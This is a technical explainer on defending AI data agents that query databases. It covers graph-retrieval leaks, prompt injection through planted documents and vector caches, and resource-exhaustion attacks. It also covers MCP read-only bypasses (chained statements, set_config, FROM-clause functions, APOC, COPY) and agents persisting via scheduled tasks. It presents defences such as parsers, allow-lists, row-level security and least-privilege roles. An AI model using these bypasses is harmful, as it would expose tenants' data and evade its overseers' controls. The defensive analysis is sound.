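| Artificial company documents | 0% | 95.4% | 16.0 out of 110 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 7.1 out of 45 |
| Annual reports | 0% | 8.5% | 0.4 out of 39 |

The wide range suggests that the risk depends heavily on how many names the tenants' documents share. Thornton designed the artificial documents to mention some of the same suppliers, staff and systems. But even without these deliberate links, 93% of a set of adversarial queries leaked. The software that built the graph had also created nodes for details such as dates and sums of money, which connected largely unrelated documents. A more carefully built graph might therefore leak less.

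The figures are also a poor guide to how sensitive the leaked items were. Thornton labelled 92% of the Enron emails as public, but counted any email from another department as a leak regardless of its label. Also, not every retrieved item appears in the final answer. Thornton's score for how often leaked names appeared in answers was 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial documents, and no higher than 0.13 for any of the three models tested on the Enron emails.

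An attacker gained little by planting documents to steer the search. Thornton tried four methods, using 9 to 20 passages each, and queries leaked an average of about 20.5 items with every method. The program's limit of 100 graph nodes capped the total, and ordinary shared names already led to other tenants' data. A user can exploit the same paths by asking about a widely shared supplier or system.

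### Checking rights at each hop

Thornton's main remedy compares the tenant and clearance labels of every item reached through the graph with those of the user, and drops any item that doesn't match. This reduced the risk to zero on all three datasets and added less than a millisecond per query.

The zero is unsurprising because, if the labels are correct, the check removes exactly the items that the measure counts. Thornton therefore warns that the system must assign the labels, rather than the person uploading a document.

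The check also made the system less useful. On the artificial documents, the average number of retrieved items fell from 110 to 56, and only 16 of the 54 lost items were unauthorised. The other 38 were shared nodes, such as suppliers and products, which failed the check because they had no tenant label. Thornton accepts the criticism that the check effectively disables travel through shared nodes, and presents it as a minimum defence.

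The tested version was less restrictive than that. It explored the graph freely and filtered the results afterwards, so it kept the user's own documents beyond a shared node. A program that stopped at every unlabelled node would lose those documents too. Thornton proposes a better version, not yet tested, that labels each shared node with all the tenants whose documents mention it, lets the search pass through if the user's tenant is on the list, and then checks the document it reaches.

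Limiting the search to one hop or to 25 graph nodes also eliminated the leaks. But a one-hop search can't get from one document to another, and doing that is much of the reason for using a graph. The node limit worked because the search stopped before it reached other tenants' documents, so it might fail on a graph with a different layout.

Thornton's program has a fixed expansion step where a developer can insert the check. A data agent that writes its own Cypher can choose any path, so the graph database itself would have to apply the check to every query.

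### Query languages inside one another

Some engines let a single statement use two query languages. Apache AGE is an extension that adds graphs to PostgreSQL. As Apache AGE's *The AGE Cypher Query Format* explains, a program passes the Cypher query as text to an SQL function:

```sql
SELECT * FROM cypher('support', $$
  MATCH (:Customer {name: 'Harlow Dental'})-[:HOLDS]->(a:Account)
  RETURN a.number
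$$) AS (number agtype);
```

In AGE, the text inside a SQL `SELECT` statement can be a Cypher command that creates nodes, and Apache's own tests for AGE include such statements. A program that checks only the SQL and treats every `SELECT` as a harmless read would therefore let the agent change the graph.

AGE doesn't allow Cypher that creates, sets or removes data in SQL statements that join tables, because such changes affect PostgreSQL's transaction system. Apache AGE's *Using Cypher in a CTE Expression* suggests avoiding this restriction by putting the Cypher in a common table expression, a named subquery at the start of an SQL statement.

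A Cypher query can also run SQL, although developers can't write the SQL directly inside it. Apache AGE's *SQL In Cypher* shows how the query can call a function that contains the SQL. The query includes the function's name but not its SQL, so a program that checks the query would also need information about what the function does.

Nesting also makes placeholders harder to use. The `cypher()` function accepts only a fixed string as its query, according to Apache AGE's tests, so a program can't pass the whole Cypher query as a parameter. It can pass individual values through a prepared statement. A developer who instead pastes a customer's name into the string creates a Cypher injection flaw inside an SQL statement.

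SQL/PGQ, the part of the SQL standard that covers graph queries, avoids the quoted string by making graph patterns part of SQL. A checker that supports the newer syntax can parse the whole query, but an older one may not recognise the pattern. In either design, one statement can combine data from tables and the graph. An agent with write access could copy a graph result into a ticket in a single tool call, so a person who approves each call would have only one chance to notice it.

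### Writes that outlast the attack

An agent with write access can move an attacker's text into a store where later users will find it. Wang and colleagues tested this by uploading documents with misleading content and asking the agent to convert them and add them to the company's data. A later analysis produced roughly the attacker's figure in 44% of attempts on Databricks and between 8% and 76% on the open-source agents. After conversion, the document looks like an ordinary company record to other analysts.

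Sometimes the program makes the copy automatically. Park's third attack exploits a vector cache, which stores earlier results with their embeddings so the program can reuse them for similar questions. The attacker submits a post or comment with a title that other users are likely to search for. When the program processes the submission and finds no matching title in the cache, it computes an embedding and stores the title and content together. Anyone who later searches for a similar title may get the attacker's text, which the model reads and may obey.

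The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the vector store, because the program writes to it for them. They also don't have to guess the victim's exact words, since the cache matches by meaning. If the company finds and deletes the original comment, the copy may stay in the cache until the company clears that too. Park demonstrates how the attack works but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably a planted title would reach its intended victims.

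### The case for a single engine

Microsoft's *The Polyglot Tax* (2026), the first of four blog posts by a program manager on the Azure SQL team, argues that companies create security problems by keeping their data in separate databases. Its example is a fraud check that needs relational, document, graph, vector and analytical data. With five databases, an agent makes five calls using five sets of credentials. Each database has its own access rules and audit log, if it has them at all. According to the post, a typical vector database uses API keys and has no row-level security or audit log.

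An auditor would have to examine all five systems to prove that one tenant can't see another's data, and a mistake in any of them could expose that data. The fourth post, also called *The Polyglot tax* (2026), instead shows a single row-level security policy that covers tables of customers, events, graph relationships and embeddings. The engine adds the tenant condition to every query on those tables, even if the model leaves it out.

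This is a strong argument. If a planted article causes the support firm's agent to request every customer's tickets, the engine will still return only the current tenant's. The same policy should stop Thornton's leak at the second hop, because another tenant's document would be a row that the user can't see. With separate stores, the firm would need to enforce these restrictions in each one and keep the rules consistent whenever a customer or employee changed.

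Microsoft sells the engine it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its own example also shows how a single policy can leave gaps. The policy covers four tables, but the sample procedure that gives an agent a customer's full context also reads `Interactions`, `Knows` and `SupportTickets`, which the policy doesn't cover. According to the post, row-level security filters all of the procedure's results by tenant, but the search for similar support tickets has no tenant condition and uses one of the uncovered tables. A developer who copied both examples into a shared database could show one tenant the resolutions of another's tickets. This is probably an oversight in sample code, and adding the missing tables to the policy would fix it, but a developer could easily make the same mistake in a real system.

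A single engine may also apply its access rules unevenly to different kinds of data. PostgreSQL has long had row-level security, but Apache AGE's *Release Notes* list support for it as a new feature of version 1.7.0, released in January 2026. Apache AGE's more detailed notes say that the same change fixed permission checks. In older versions, the rules on a company's ordinary tables may not protect its graph.

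### Whether the engine knows who is asking

Even a complete policy works only if the engine can identify the user behind each query. Microsoft's policy compares each row's tenant with a value stored in the database session. In its recommended design, the MCP server verifies the user's login token, takes the tenant from it and sets the session value before running the query. The model doesn't choose the tenant, and Microsoft advises against letting it write SQL at all.

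If the agent can run any SQL it likes, the same policy may offer little protection. Microsoft's demonstration switches from tenant 100 to tenant 200 with one statement. An agent could do the same unless the application locked the tenant value or the database prevented the agent from changing it. A single engine behind an unrestricted service account would then give an attacker access to the tables, graph and embeddings through one login.

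Separate stores can also filter by user. PuppyGraph's *Row-Level Security (RLS)* describes a graph engine that queries data in other databases and looks up each authenticated user's rights in a table. The engine applies the filters automatically, whatever Cypher the user or agent writes. Three separate stores that each receive the user's identity could therefore protect a tenant better than one engine that receives only a service account's identity. Passing the user's identity to the engines a company already has helps much more than moving everything into one engine, although Microsoft is right that three stores give the company more chances to make a mistake.

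The identity also has to reach any cache in front of the database. Readyset's *Row-Level Security* warns that a cache that ignored the session could serve one tenant's rows to another, because the same query can return different rows for different users. Readyset's database cache therefore stores results separately according to the session details that the access rules use. A vector cache like the one in Park's attack would need similar protection, or a user could receive an answer retrieved for someone else.

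Passing the user's identity to the database doesn't stop every attack, because the user may be an honest employee with broad rights. When a staff member at the support firm triggers the planted card reader article, the agent can use that person's login instead of a service account. The attacker gets at most ten customers if the staff member is allowed to see only ten, but if the job requires access to every customer, the engine will correctly allow the query and the agent can still post the full list on the attacker's ticket.

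## Checking and sandboxing queries before they run

A data agent's query passes through ordinary program code between the model and the database. Developers can use that code to check the query, rewrite it, limit it or run it somewhere isolated, so that it can perform only permitted operations. This is called query sandboxing, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. For example, the support firm's program can reject a statement that deletes the tickets table, no matter who persuaded the model to write it.

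Pedro and colleagues built several of these measures into LangShield, a set of LangChain extensions that add code at three points. Before the program builds the prompt, LangShield can add data to it. After the model returns a query, LangShield can reject or change the query. Before the model sees the results, a second model can inspect them for planted instructions.

Many MCP servers have a simpler protection, a "read-only" mode. Several of these modes have failed, usually because the code checked the text of a query and incorrectly predicted what the database would do with it.

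### From text to a syntax tree

The crudest check searches a query for forbidden words such as `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. At the support firm, this would block a harmless search for tickets about a "firmware update". It would also miss any dangerous word the developer left off the list.

AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL had an incomplete list of banned commands and functions. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes how an outsider could plant SQL in content that a legitimate user's agent later submits, to modify data that the server was only supposed to read. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, which compares the code before and after the repair, shows that the old list banned the command `SET`, which changes a database session's settings, but not the function `set_config`, which does the same thing from inside a `SELECT`. The server searched for `SET` as a whole word, so the longer name didn't match.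 An attacker could also hide some banned function names by putting them in double quotes.

If a company keeps the current tenant's number in a session setting, a function like this could let the agent switch to another tenant. Version 1.1.7 fixes the flaw. According to HOL, AWS released that version on 25 June 2026, ten weeks before it published the security bulletin, so companies that update only after a bulletin went without the fix during that time.

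A parser is more reliable than a word search. It converts the query into a syntax tree, a structure that records what each part of the query does. For the support firm's query on Harlow Dental's open tickets, a simplified tree looks like this:

```
SELECT statement
  columns: ticket_id, subject, body
  table:   tickets
  filter:  AND
             customer_id = 4182
             status = 'open'
```

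A parse tree represents the words "firmware update" as a text value and a real `UPDATE` as a statement, however the attacker has spaced or quoted it. The tree also lists the tables and functions that the query uses, which the later checks need.

The parser has to interpret the query exactly as the database does. MySQL, for example, runs the text inside one special kind of comment, which a parser for another SQL dialect would ignore. An SQL parser also can't check a Cypher query inside an Apache AGE function call, because it treats it as a string. The safe rule is to reject any query the parser can't fully interpret, even though this will block some legitimate ones.

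### One statement at a time

Many database libraries accept several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. This defeats any check that examines only the start of the string.

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, had this problem in an MCP tool for read-only queries. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool accepted any query that began with a permitted word and contained no phrase from a banned list. It then sent the whole string over a connection that allowed multiple statements. Sawicki submitted a harmless `SELECT` followed by a table-renaming command, which the list didn't cover. The tool returned only the result of the `SELECT`, so the caller saw an ordinary successful read. The flaw affects versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, and version 4.0.9 fixes it. An attacker could exploit it only if the MCP feature was switched on and they could reach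 it.

Anthropic's archived PostgreSQL server, which TrendAI used in its ticket attack, relied on the database rather than a word list to block changes. It ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses changes to ordinary tables, and then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs found that the query string could first end the transaction and then change data, which the server's rollback could not undo because the transaction was already over.

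A login without write access would have prevented the change, but the attacker could still have made other users' queries fail. The server reused open database connections for later requests. Datadog showed that a query could leave the transaction and set the connection's time limit to one millisecond, so other users' queries on that connection would fail if they took longer. The setting lasted until the connection had been idle for ten seconds.

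The repair sends the model's query as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL allows only one statement in each prepared statement, so the query string can't end the transaction and then write. The repaired server also closes the connection after each request, which discards any changed settings.

Version 0.1.4 of Zed Industries' fork, `@zeddotdev/postgres-context-server`, includes both changes, but version 0.6.2 of Anthropic's own package does not. A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic corrected the source code on the day it archived the project in May 2025 but never published a package with the correction, so developers who installed the server in the usual way still got the flawed version.

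A parser can also enforce this rule by counting the statements in the string. An agent can easily comply by sending a second statement in a separate request. The program still has to check the statement's type, because a single `DELETE` would pass the count.

### Allowing only certain statements and functions

LangShield's query checker parses the model's SQL and permits only `SELECT` statements. It doesn't examine the prompt, so the attacker's wording doesn't affect the check. Pedro and colleagues report that it stopped four of their seven attacks: deleting a table, changing records, getting around a ban on writing to the database, and secretly changing an email address. It added an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query.

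They call this a complete solution to the last two attacks, as long as the filter allows only `SELECT`. The claim is fair for the `DROP` and `UPDATE` statements in those attacks, but a `SELECT` can also have side effects.

A query that begins with `SELECT` can still do damage by calling a function. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes an MCP server from ExecuteAutomation that accepted any query beginning with "select". Such a query can call PostgreSQL's built-in functions that disconnect other users, or any custom functions a company has written to update tables. The server also allowed several statements in one string. Versions up to 1.1.0 have these flaws, and OSV lists no fixed version.

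A `WITH` clause, which defines named subqueries for the main query, can also contain a write. In PostgreSQL, one of those subqueries can delete rows and pass them to an outer `SELECT`. The checker therefore has to examine every part of the tree, not only the outermost statement.

An allow-list of functions is safer than a list of banned ones. The support firm's agent might need `count`, `avg` and a few date functions, and the program can reject everything else. If an administrator later installs an extension with dangerous functions, the allow-list blocks them unless somebody adds them, while a list of banned names would let them through.

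An allow-list works only if the program applies it everywhere a function can appear. Postgres MCP Pro, another MCP server for PostgreSQL, checked function names in its restricted mode. But VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the server skipped this check in the `FROM` clause, where a function can take the place of a table. The server used a parser, but the code that went through the parse tree missed this kind of branch. An attacker could use this to read files from the database server's disk if the database login had permission to read them. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* lists no fixed version.

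Graph queries can get around read-only checks in a similar way. In Cypher, `CALL` runs a procedure stored in the database, and many companies install APOC, a library with hundreds of them. Some change data or load it from other machines, but their names don't have to contain any of Cypher's write keywords. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026) records that certain APOC procedures bypassed the read-only mode of Neo4j's MCP server for Cypher. Version 0.6.0 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-35402, with stricter checks. The advisory adds that the only way to guarantee what the server does is to limit the permissions of its database credentials. It also recommends enabling only the APOC procedures a company needs.

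The Neo4j flaw has a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, compared with 9.2 for the one in Postgres MCP Pro. Those scores are for typical conditions, so a company that had given the Neo4j server an administrator's login and enabled every procedure would be in much more danger than a score of 2.3 would normally mean.

*PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write test queries for a company's graph and checks them before they run. The program first rejects queries that contain Cypher keywords for writing or administration. It then checks that the labels, relationship types and directions in the query match those in the graph, and runs the query with read-only credentials in a read-only session. The schema check mainly catches the model's mistakes, and only 2 of 4,925 candidate queries failed it. A developer could also use it for security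 by comparing each query with a shorter list of permitted labels and relationship types. If the support firm left `UNDER_INVESTIGATION_BY` off the list, the program would reject any query that named it, even if an attacker had guessed that it existed. Queries that match any relationship type without naming one would need a separate rule.

### Rewriting a query for the current user

An ordinary `SELECT` can pass all these checks and still request another person's data. LangShield deals with this by rewriting the query. In the job marketplace, suppose that user 5 persuades the chatbot to fetch every email address:

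```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

A configuration file tells LangShield that `users` contains sensitive data and that each person may see only their own row. LangShield finds the table in the parsed query and replaces it with a subquery:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The database first runs the inner query, which returns only user 5's row. The outer query then takes the email address from that row, so the attacker learns only their own address.

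This also stops the attacker who claims to be user 2. The claim leads the model to add the condition `user_id = 2`, but the rewritten inner query still returns only user 5's row, so the outer query finds no match. The number 5 has to come from the login system, because an attacker could manipulate the model into supplying a different one.

Rewriting took an average of 1.87 milliseconds, but it can produce wrong answers without warning. If user 5 asks how many people have registered with the marketplace, the rewritten query counts only that user, and the chatbot may report that the site has one user. A developer could tell the model about the filter or provide a separate query for totals.

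The rewriter also has to replace every reference to a sensitive table, including those inside joins and subqueries. It can't detect references inside stored functions. PIPE-Cypher, which rewrites queries only to tidy them, leaves a query unchanged if it contains a difficult construction such as `UNION` or `CALL`. That is sensible for tidying, but in access control an unchanged query could return everybody's data, so a security rewriter should reject any query it can't rewrite.

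LangShield can also reduce reads through what Pedro and colleagues call preloading. The program fetches the current user's data and puts it in the prompt before the model sees the question, so the model can answer a question about "my" email address without a query. This suits small amounts of data, because every row adds cost and takes up space in the prompt.

The table shows which of the seven attacks each measure stopped.

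| Attack | Checking | Rewriting | Preloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Yes | No | No |
| Change records | Yes | No | No |
| Copy out a table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Get around a ban on writing | Yes | No | No |
| Get around a ban on reading others' data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make the chatbot give a false answer | No | No | No |
| Change an email address and hide it | Yes | No | No |

Preloading is a weaker defense than it appears in the table. It makes a query unnecessary but doesn't block one, so an agent that still has access to the `users` table could run the attacker's query anyway. Preloading would be much stronger if the developer also removed the agent's access to that table.

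None of the three measures stopped the false answer, because the agent's query was legitimate and the harm came from the text the query returned. Pedro and colleagues also tested LangShield against attacks they had designed before building it. An attacker who knew about the checker would probably look for a function with side effects instead of trying another `UPDATE`.

### What a read-only transaction misses

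A read-only transaction is still useful as long as the query can't end it. PostgreSQL enforces the restriction while it runs the statement, so it also blocks table changes that a checker missed inside a function or a `WITH` clause.

But some harmful operations don't change any tables. One form of PostgreSQL's `COPY` command reads rows and passes them to a program on the server. The database treats this as reading, even though the program could be almost any operating system command. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that AWS's PostgreSQL server allowed this command in its default read-only mode. The flaw affected only companies that ran their own PostgreSQL server and gave the agent's login superuser rights or specific permission to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes this flaw too.

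A read-only transaction doesn't stop a query from reading a file on the server's disk or disconnecting another user, because neither action changes the tables. A developer who relies on one therefore still needs the allow-list of functions, or a login that can't call the dangerous ones.

Failures of this kind are not limited to a few careless projects. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarises a July 2026 series by the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand, who found ways around the read-only modes of 14 SQL servers for MCP. They had three main causes:

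- Some servers used lists of banned words with gaps. One gap was `SET`, which can change a database user's password.
- Others validated queries too weakly and accepted several statements or a hidden one in a `WITH` clause.
- The rest pasted tool arguments into SQL, which allowed ordinary SQL injection.

In at least one case, Hildebrand combined flaws to run code on the database's host machine. Vivek doesn't give the number of servers tested, so the 14 can't be turned into a failure rate, and he founded a company that sells a hosted alternative, which gives him a reason to emphasise the danger. But the causes match those in the advisories from AWS, OSV and Sawicki. Several of those advisories recommend a login with fewer rights as the more dependable protection.

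Even a flawless read-only mode only prevents changes to the data. The agent might still reveal what it reads in an answer or send it out through another tool. Willison (2025), in *6th July 2025*, saw "enormous risk" in connecting an agent to a database with read-only mode on.

### Limits on rows, time and cost

A program can cap the rows a query returns, usually by adding a `LIMIT` when the model leaves it out, and can stop queries that take too long. Socket, which catalogues open-source packages, lists an MCP server for MariaDB that allows 1,000 rows and 30 seconds by default. These limits can have gaps. In August 2026, pgEdge, a PostgreSQL company, closed two gaps in the row limit of its query tool, and version 1.1.0-beta3 is the first published release with the fix.

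A row limit restricts how many rows a query returns but doesn't limit the work the database does to produce them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer. On a table of 30 million customers, this query produces so many intermediate results that the database runs out of memory, even if the final answer is a single number.

Wang and colleagues tested whether attackers could use up a company's computing resources with requests that break no rules. They counted an attack as successful if it used more than about five times the running time or tokens of a comparable harmless task. The table shows three of their techniques, each attempted 25 times.

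| System | One very costly query | Many searches of little value | Repeated or circular searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAnalyze | 60% | 68% | 24% |
| LAMBDA | 36% | 48% | 52% |
| DB-GPT | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| DataInterpreter | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Databricks Genie | 24% | 76% | 80% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 16% | 0% |

The two commercial products don't expose the detailed running times and token counts that the researchers used for the others, so their rows may not be strictly comparable. DataInterpreter again looks safe mainly because it often failed to connect to the database. Databricks blocked almost every attempt to make it break its rules but did badly here, probably because a long investigation resembles a data agent's normal work.

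LAMBDA had the worst slowdowns. Its successful attacks with a resource-intensive query took on average 46.2 times as long as the harmless task. In 8 cases, the query exceeded the researchers' cap of 1,800 seconds. LAMBDA runs queries inside a Python session and cannot cancel one that has started, so the agent stopped responding for half an hour.

In one of these cases, the query paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. A computer that processed a billion pairs a second would need more than two days. Because of the cap, the average of 46.2 is lower than it would have been if the researchers had let the queries finish.

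A time limit would have stopped this query if the database had enforced it. If only the program times out, the database may keep running the query. The agent's query also must not be able to change the limit. Datadog's attacker set it to one millisecond to block other users, but an attacker with a long-running query could remove it in the same way.

A program can also ask the database to estimate how much work a query will take and reject those that need too much. The estimate depends on the database's statistics about each table, which an outsider may be able to make misleading. Suppose the support firm joins tickets to device logs by serial number, and each table has 10,000 rows. If no serial number repeats within either table, the join returns at most 10,000 rows. If every row has the same serial number, it returns 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million. Wang and colleagues warn that even a few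 skewed values can multiply the work a query takes many times over. A time limit still works when the estimate is wrong, so it makes sense to use both.

Limits on single queries don't stop an agent that runs many small ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and make sure the results agree. With 37 defects in 1,000 units, Python returns 0.037, but SQL may use integer division and return 0. The agent can then keep repeating the calculation, looking for a data error that doesn't exist. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 40% of attempts on Databricks and in 12% to 20% on the open-source systems. To contain them, the program needs to limit the total queries, time and tokens that one request can use.

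Resource limits do little to protect secrets. A query that fetches one password takes a fraction of a second and returns one row.

### Replicas and containers

The remaining layer is to run the query on a replica, a copy of the database that receives continuous updates from the original. A PostgreSQL replica of this kind accepts no other changes to its tables, so an attacker can't write to it by ending a transaction early. A query that uses a lot of resources slows down the replica instead of the database that customers are using.

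The support firm could run its agent's queries on a replica, but the replica would contain the same private data, so an attacker could read it just as easily. Functions that read files or contact other machines might also still work. An anonymised copy would protect the data better, but then the agent couldn't tell a staff member who manages Harlow Dental's account. If the agent also has to update tickets, it needs a separate tool that can write to the original database, but only to do the required job, such as setting a ticket's priority.

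A container isolates a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. This isolation matters because many data agents also write and run Python code to analyse query results. Wang and colleagues tested code injection, in which an attacker plants code in a database field or note and the agent includes it in a program. The attack worked in 68% of attempts on DB-GPT with its usual model, the highest rate among the four open-source agents.

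DB-GPT runs this code in a Docker container, which stopped the 17 of 150 rule-breaking attacks (11%) that reached it from going further. On the other three open-source agents, 25 of 450 such attacks reached the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. Some created scheduled tasks that would repeat the attacker's actions after the session ended.

This is good evidence that a container limits the damage, but 17 cases are too few to show that attackers can't escape it. Even if attackers could escape in one of every six cases, there would be nearly a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 17.

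The container also doesn't protect the database. The agent's code needs a database connection, so injected code inside the container may be able to use the same connection. It could then run queries directly and bypass any checker that examines only the SQL the model sends through its query tool. The support firm should therefore put the checker between the container and the database and keep the database password out of the container.

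### Approved queries instead of free-form SQL

Much of this work is unnecessary if the model only chooses from parameterised queries written in advance, as Pedro and colleagues recommend. At the support firm, one of these might be:

```sql
SELECT ticket_id, subject, body FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ?
```

The program fills in the customer number from the user's login, and the model supplies only the status. If a visitor convinces the model that they work for Harlow Dental, the query still returns the visitor's own tickets.

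| | Free-form SQL with checks | Approved queries |
|---|---|---|
| What the model provides | A whole statement | The name of a query and some values |
| What the developer has to anticipate | Every harmful statement and function | Harmful values and combinations of queries |
| Cost of a query | Hard to know in advance | The developer can measure it beforehand |
| An unexpected question | The agent can try to answer it | The agent has to wait for a new query |

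The last row is the drawback of this design. Suppose a manager asks which card reader models most often fail again within a month of a repair. An agent that writes SQL can work out how to join the tickets to the repair records and compare the dates, but an agent limited to approved queries can answer only if somebody has already written one for that comparison.

Optional filters help somewhat. A ticket query with five filters that the model can switch on or off covers 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, but it can't use a table the developer didn't include. The firm could record the questions the agent fails to answer and write new queries for the common ones.

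Datadog Security Labs describes the same tension. Developers of traditional applications would never run arbitrary SQL from a user and would let the user control only a few values. But companies often want agents to have more open-ended tools, and Datadog blames some unsafe designs on this demand.

A company can choose differently for different groups of users. The support firm's customers mostly ask about their own tickets, devices and bills, so a few dozen approved queries could serve them well. The firm also knows least about these users, so free-form SQL is hardest to justify in their chat window. The firm's analysts need more freedom, so it could let their agent write SQL on a replica, with the parser, allow-lists and time limits in place.

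Approved queries can still leak data through differencing if one of them returns totals for any group of customers the user selects. The developer could offer totals only for fixed regions that each contain many customers. This would make differencing much harder but would also rule out many comparisons an analyst might want.

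## Limiting what the database account can reach

A query checker has to detect a harmful query before it runs, but the database enforces the account's permissions even when the checker misses one. Deciding which permissions the account should have is difficult because one agent works for many people on many tasks.

### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the current task requires it. Its effective rights are the intersection (∩) of three sets, meaning whatever belongs to all of them:

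effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

Suppose the support firm has 900 customers, and one clerk looks after 40 of them, including Harlow Dental. The clerk is also allowed to issue refunds, but the firm doesn't let its agent do that. The clerk asks the agent to summarise Harlow Dental's open tickets.

| Action | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | Task's needs | Under the rule | With an unrestricted service account |
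|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow Dental's open tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read tickets from the clerk's other 39 customers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Read tickets from another clerk's customers | No | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | Refused | Allowed |

The service account replaces all three sets with its own rights, so the database allows everything in the last column. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) argues that an agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That would protect the other clerks' customers, but the agent could still issue refunds, because the clerk can.

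*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for a person without constraints, from delegation limited by subject, condition or time. If the agent uses the clerk's login, it has full delegation. A limited delegation might cover only Harlow Dental's tickets for the next ten minutes.

An agent can drop these limits when it passes work to another agent. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment system accepts the instruction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that prevent this because an agent can't expand the rights they grant when it passes them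 on.

A database can enforce the user's and the agent's rights, but it has no record of the task, so the program has to limit the agent to what the task requires. When the clerk opens Harlow Dental's page, for instance, the program can restrict the agent to that customer, or offer it only the tools for reading tickets. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested the second approach on 200 tasks, using a proxy that removed unauthorised tools from the list before it reached the model. No model selected an unauthorised tool, but this result follows from the test's design, since a model can hardly choose a tool that isn't on its list.

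### A role for the clerk's agent

In the relational store, the firm starts with a role, which is a database account with its own permissions. AWS's PostgreSQL server had an incomplete list of banned commands until version 1.1.7, and in its bulletin on the flaw, AWS recommends a dedicated role as the strongest control. For reading, the role should be able to connect and run `SELECT` in the schemas the agent needs, and its transactions should be set to read-only. If the agent also has to write, the firm should grant only the kinds of change it needs, on specific tables.

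For the clerk's agent, that might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON support.tickets, support.assignments,
  support.agent_customers TO support_agent;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The last line only sets a default, which a query can turn off. The stronger protection is that the role has no write permission on any of these tables.

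`agent_customers` is a view, a saved query that the agent can use like a table. The real `customers` table also contains credit limits, so the view leaves them out:

```sql
CREATE VIEW support.agent_customers AS
SELECT customer_id, name, phone FROM support.customers;
```

If the agent can query customer data only through a view that omits the credit limit column, it can't read a credit limit or use one in a condition, so an attacker can't work out a limit by counting customers above a given figure. Masking the column gives less protection. Microsoft's Dynamic Data Masking returns the row but obscures the sensitive column. An agent that writes its own SQL can still filter on the real value, so the counting method still works.

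Views also suit agents better than rights on individual columns. If the role may read only three columns of `customers`, PostgreSQL rejects a `SELECT *` query on the table, which models often write. The same query on a view containing only those columns returns all three.

Microsoft recommends going further and granting the agent only permission to run certain stored procedures, with no access to the tables. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can call those procedures but can't explore the database. This applies the approved-queries approach inside the database, and the agent loses the same flexibility.

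### Filtering the clerk's rows

The role and the view limit the tables and columns, but the agent can still read all 900 customers' tickets. Row-level security narrows this to the clerk's 40. The firm keeps a table of assignments that links clerks to customers and adds a policy to `tickets`:

```sql
ALTER TABLE support.tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY clerk_tickets ON support.tickets FOR SELECT
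USING (customer_id IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM support.assignments
  WHERE clerk_id = current_setting('app.clerk_id')::int));
```

PostgreSQL now adds this condition to every query the agent runs on `tickets`. If the clerk's number is 27, the database looks up clerk 27's customers and returns only their tickets. The agent needs read access to `assignments` for this to work, but it must not have write access. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent assign all 900 customers to clerk 27.

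AWS warns against connecting an agent as a superuser, as `rds_superuser` or as the cluster's master user, because these accounts bypass row-level security policies. They can also read the database's stored credentials and disconnect other users. In PostgreSQL, a role with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute also bypasses the policies, and so does a table's owner unless the firm has forced the policies to apply to owners. An agent that signs in with the account that created the tables may therefore see every row. The Supabase demonstration also worked because the agent's role bypassed policies that were still in place.

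A PostgreSQL view normally reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner. If the same administrator owns both the `customers` table and the `agent_customers` view, a policy on the table won't filter what the agent reads through the view. The firm can give the view a separate owner without special rights, or force the policy to apply to the table's owner. Functions that run with their owner's rights create the same problem, so the firm should check which ones the agent's role can call.

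### Telling the database who is asking

The policy depends on `app.clerk_id`, a value attached to the database connection. The program sets this value from the clerk's verified login, as in Microsoft's design, so it stays the same even if someone writes in a ticket that the reader is clerk 31.

However, an ordinary PostgreSQL session can change a custom setting of this kind, so an injected agent that writes its own SQL could switch from clerk 27 to clerk 31.

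Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that an application using SQL Server can make a session value read-only for as long as the connection lasts, so that later queries can't change it. Microsoft's sample code sets the tenant without this option, so a developer who copies the code has to add it. MySQL's session variables can't be made read-only.

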